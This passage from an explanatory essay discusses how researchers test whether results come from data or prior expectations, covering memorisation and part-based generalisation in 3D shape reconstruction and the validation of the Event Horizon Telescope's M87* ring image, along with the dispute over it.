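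The network lost about a third of its score on new classes when the orientation was fixed, but almost nothing when the camera was tilted freely. The same training images can therefore lead to recognition or to something more general, depending on the task.

Thai and colleagues also trained the network on ABC, a collection of computer-aided designs that look very different from ShapeNet's objects. On the new ShapeNet classes it scored 0.50, compared with 0.51 after training on ShapeNet, and it did slightly better on the hidden surfaces (0.41 against 0.38). On ABC, however, the network trained on ShapeNet scored 0.44 and 17% of its outputs were empty, while the network trained on ABC scored 0.62. Thai and colleagues suggest that ABC's greater variety of shapes explains the difference.

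A network that outperforms retrieval of whole shapes may still be retrieving parts. *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) reconstructed shapes by finding the nearest training match for each small patch of a depth image and assembling the corresponding pieces of 3D shape. The results were roughly right but less smooth than a network's, and each shape took about 3 hours instead of 4 seconds. The paper attributes success on new categories to recombining local parts, whether by retrieval or with a network. Diffusion models that build new images from training patches do something similar. A retrieval baseline should therefore include patches as well as whole examples.

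Another improvement is to check whether outputs are closer to the training set than real, unseen examples are. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how far 100 generated chairs and 100 held-out chairs were from their nearest training chairs. An older shape generator, LAS-Diffusion, scored −7.02, meaning that a random generated chair was closer to the training set than a random held-out one about 79% of the time. Two other models had positive scores (4.56 and 9.25), so their chairs tended to be further from the training set than real ones. The largest version of the more recent Trellis, tested on its whole training collection, scored −2.19, or about 59%. Badly made shapes can also produce a positive score, so Pu and colleagues recommend comparing only models of similar quality.

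*SAM 3D* (2025), which presents a large model for reconstructing objects from single photographs, treats familiarity with an object as a legitimate cue to its shape, along with shading and texture. Nobody can infer the back of a chair without knowing something about chairs. Recognition becomes a fault when the model ignores visible details that distinguish this chair from others. The paper also introduces a test set of 1,000 real images with 3D shapes made by professional artists, so that testing doesn't rely only on rendered objects.

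### Would the telescope have shown a ring anyway?

Astronomers expected the first image of the black hole M87* to show a ring, and it did. As with the output of a network trained on one kind of object, this raised the question of whether the result came from the data or from prior expectations. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes two stages of work meant to prevent those expectations from producing the ring.

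In the first stage, four teams worked separately for seven weeks and were not allowed to discuss their images or the data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, a traditional method that builds an image from points, and two used methods that search for an image fitting both the data and general assumptions such as smoothness. All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds wide and brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and the distribution of light around it varied considerably. Separating the teams protected against their influencing each other, but not against bias from an expectation they all shared.

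The second stage used known objects to choose the software settings. The collaboration simulated observations of a ring, a crescent and two objects that were not ring-like, a filled disk and a pair of bright spots. It chose their sizes so that the simulated data resembled the real data in several respects, then added a faint jet and realistic telescope errors. It then used three software packages to reconstruct the four objects and M87* with every combination of settings on a grid.

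| Software | Combinations tried | Combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP (CLEAN) | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 |

A combination had to fit the M87* data on all four days, with χ² below 2. Its reconstructions of the known objects also had to be, on average, at least as accurate as the true images blurred to the telescope's resolution. DIFMAP usually failed the first condition until the collaboration allowed for an extra error of 10% in each measurement. This lowered one χ² value for its main 5 April image from 6.03 to 0.85, so the condition was fairly lenient for DIFMAP.

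Choosing settings on four objects could have favoured images like those four. To test this, the collaboration left out each object in turn and chose the settings using the other three. With the disk left out, all three packages still reconstructed it as a disk, which is strong evidence that the procedure didn't turn every compact object into a ring. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2019) separately fitted simple shapes directly to the data, ruled out a filled disk with high confidence, and found that the ring was at least ten times as bright as its centre.

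However, leaving one object out didn't test the assumption that the source was compact, because all four had their bright parts within about 70 microarcseconds. The collaboration argued that bright features farther out would have caused changes over time that a compact image couldn't fit.

#### The dispute

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and found no ring. Their image shows a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away and a jet. They argue that because the telescope network lacks measurements at a scale of about 40 microarcseconds, a single point produces false side peaks at roughly that distance. Forcing all the light into a narrow frame could then turn these peaks into a ring. They also report that simulated data from a single point can produce a ring.

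The point-source simulation is the right kind of control, and its ring would count against the published procedure if accepted settings produced it and it also fitted the simulated data. Fitting a ring to uncorrected point-source data would be difficult, because a point gives the same signal strength for every pair of telescopes, while M87*'s signal almost vanishes at two separations. The procedure also did not turn the disk or the pair of spots into rings in simulations with the same telescope coverage, so the missing measurements don't produce a ring by themselves.

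Miyoshi and colleagues report that their image fits the signal strengths better than the ring does, but they first adjusted the data to agree with their image, and they acknowledge that the comparison is therefore not independent. Closure phases are a fairer test because errors at individual telescopes cancel out. The two images fit the closure phases about equally well, with typical errors on the first two days of 40.5° for theirs and 38.5° for the ring.

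The collaboration's reply, quoted in Miyoshi, Kato and Makino's *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), cites four independent analyses that recovered the ring with different techniques. A fault in one program is therefore unlikely, but the analyses used the same observations, so they can't rule out an effect of the telescopes' positions. Feng and colleagues' four priors have the same limitation and also shared a narrow frame. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), a follow-up to the critique of the same name, argues that the other ring results have the same origin.

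New observations are more useful than another analysis of the old ones. Feng and colleagues cite images from a year later that still show the black hole's shadow, so the shadow is unlikely to be an accident of noise in the 2017 data. A different telescope network, observing at a longer wavelength, also found a ring-like structure, about 64 microarcseconds across. *Imaging a ring-like structure and the extended jet of M87* (2024) re-examined those data with several methods, all of which showed two bright spots within the ring. The paper describes the spots as more likely to be real than not, but doesn't rule out an artefact of sparse coverage.

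The tests on known objects, the direct fits and the later observations together make the ring much more likely than the alternative image, but they give less support to the ring's finer details. Researchers test newer methods in similar ways. *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025), for example, again includes a disk and a double source among its simulated objects.
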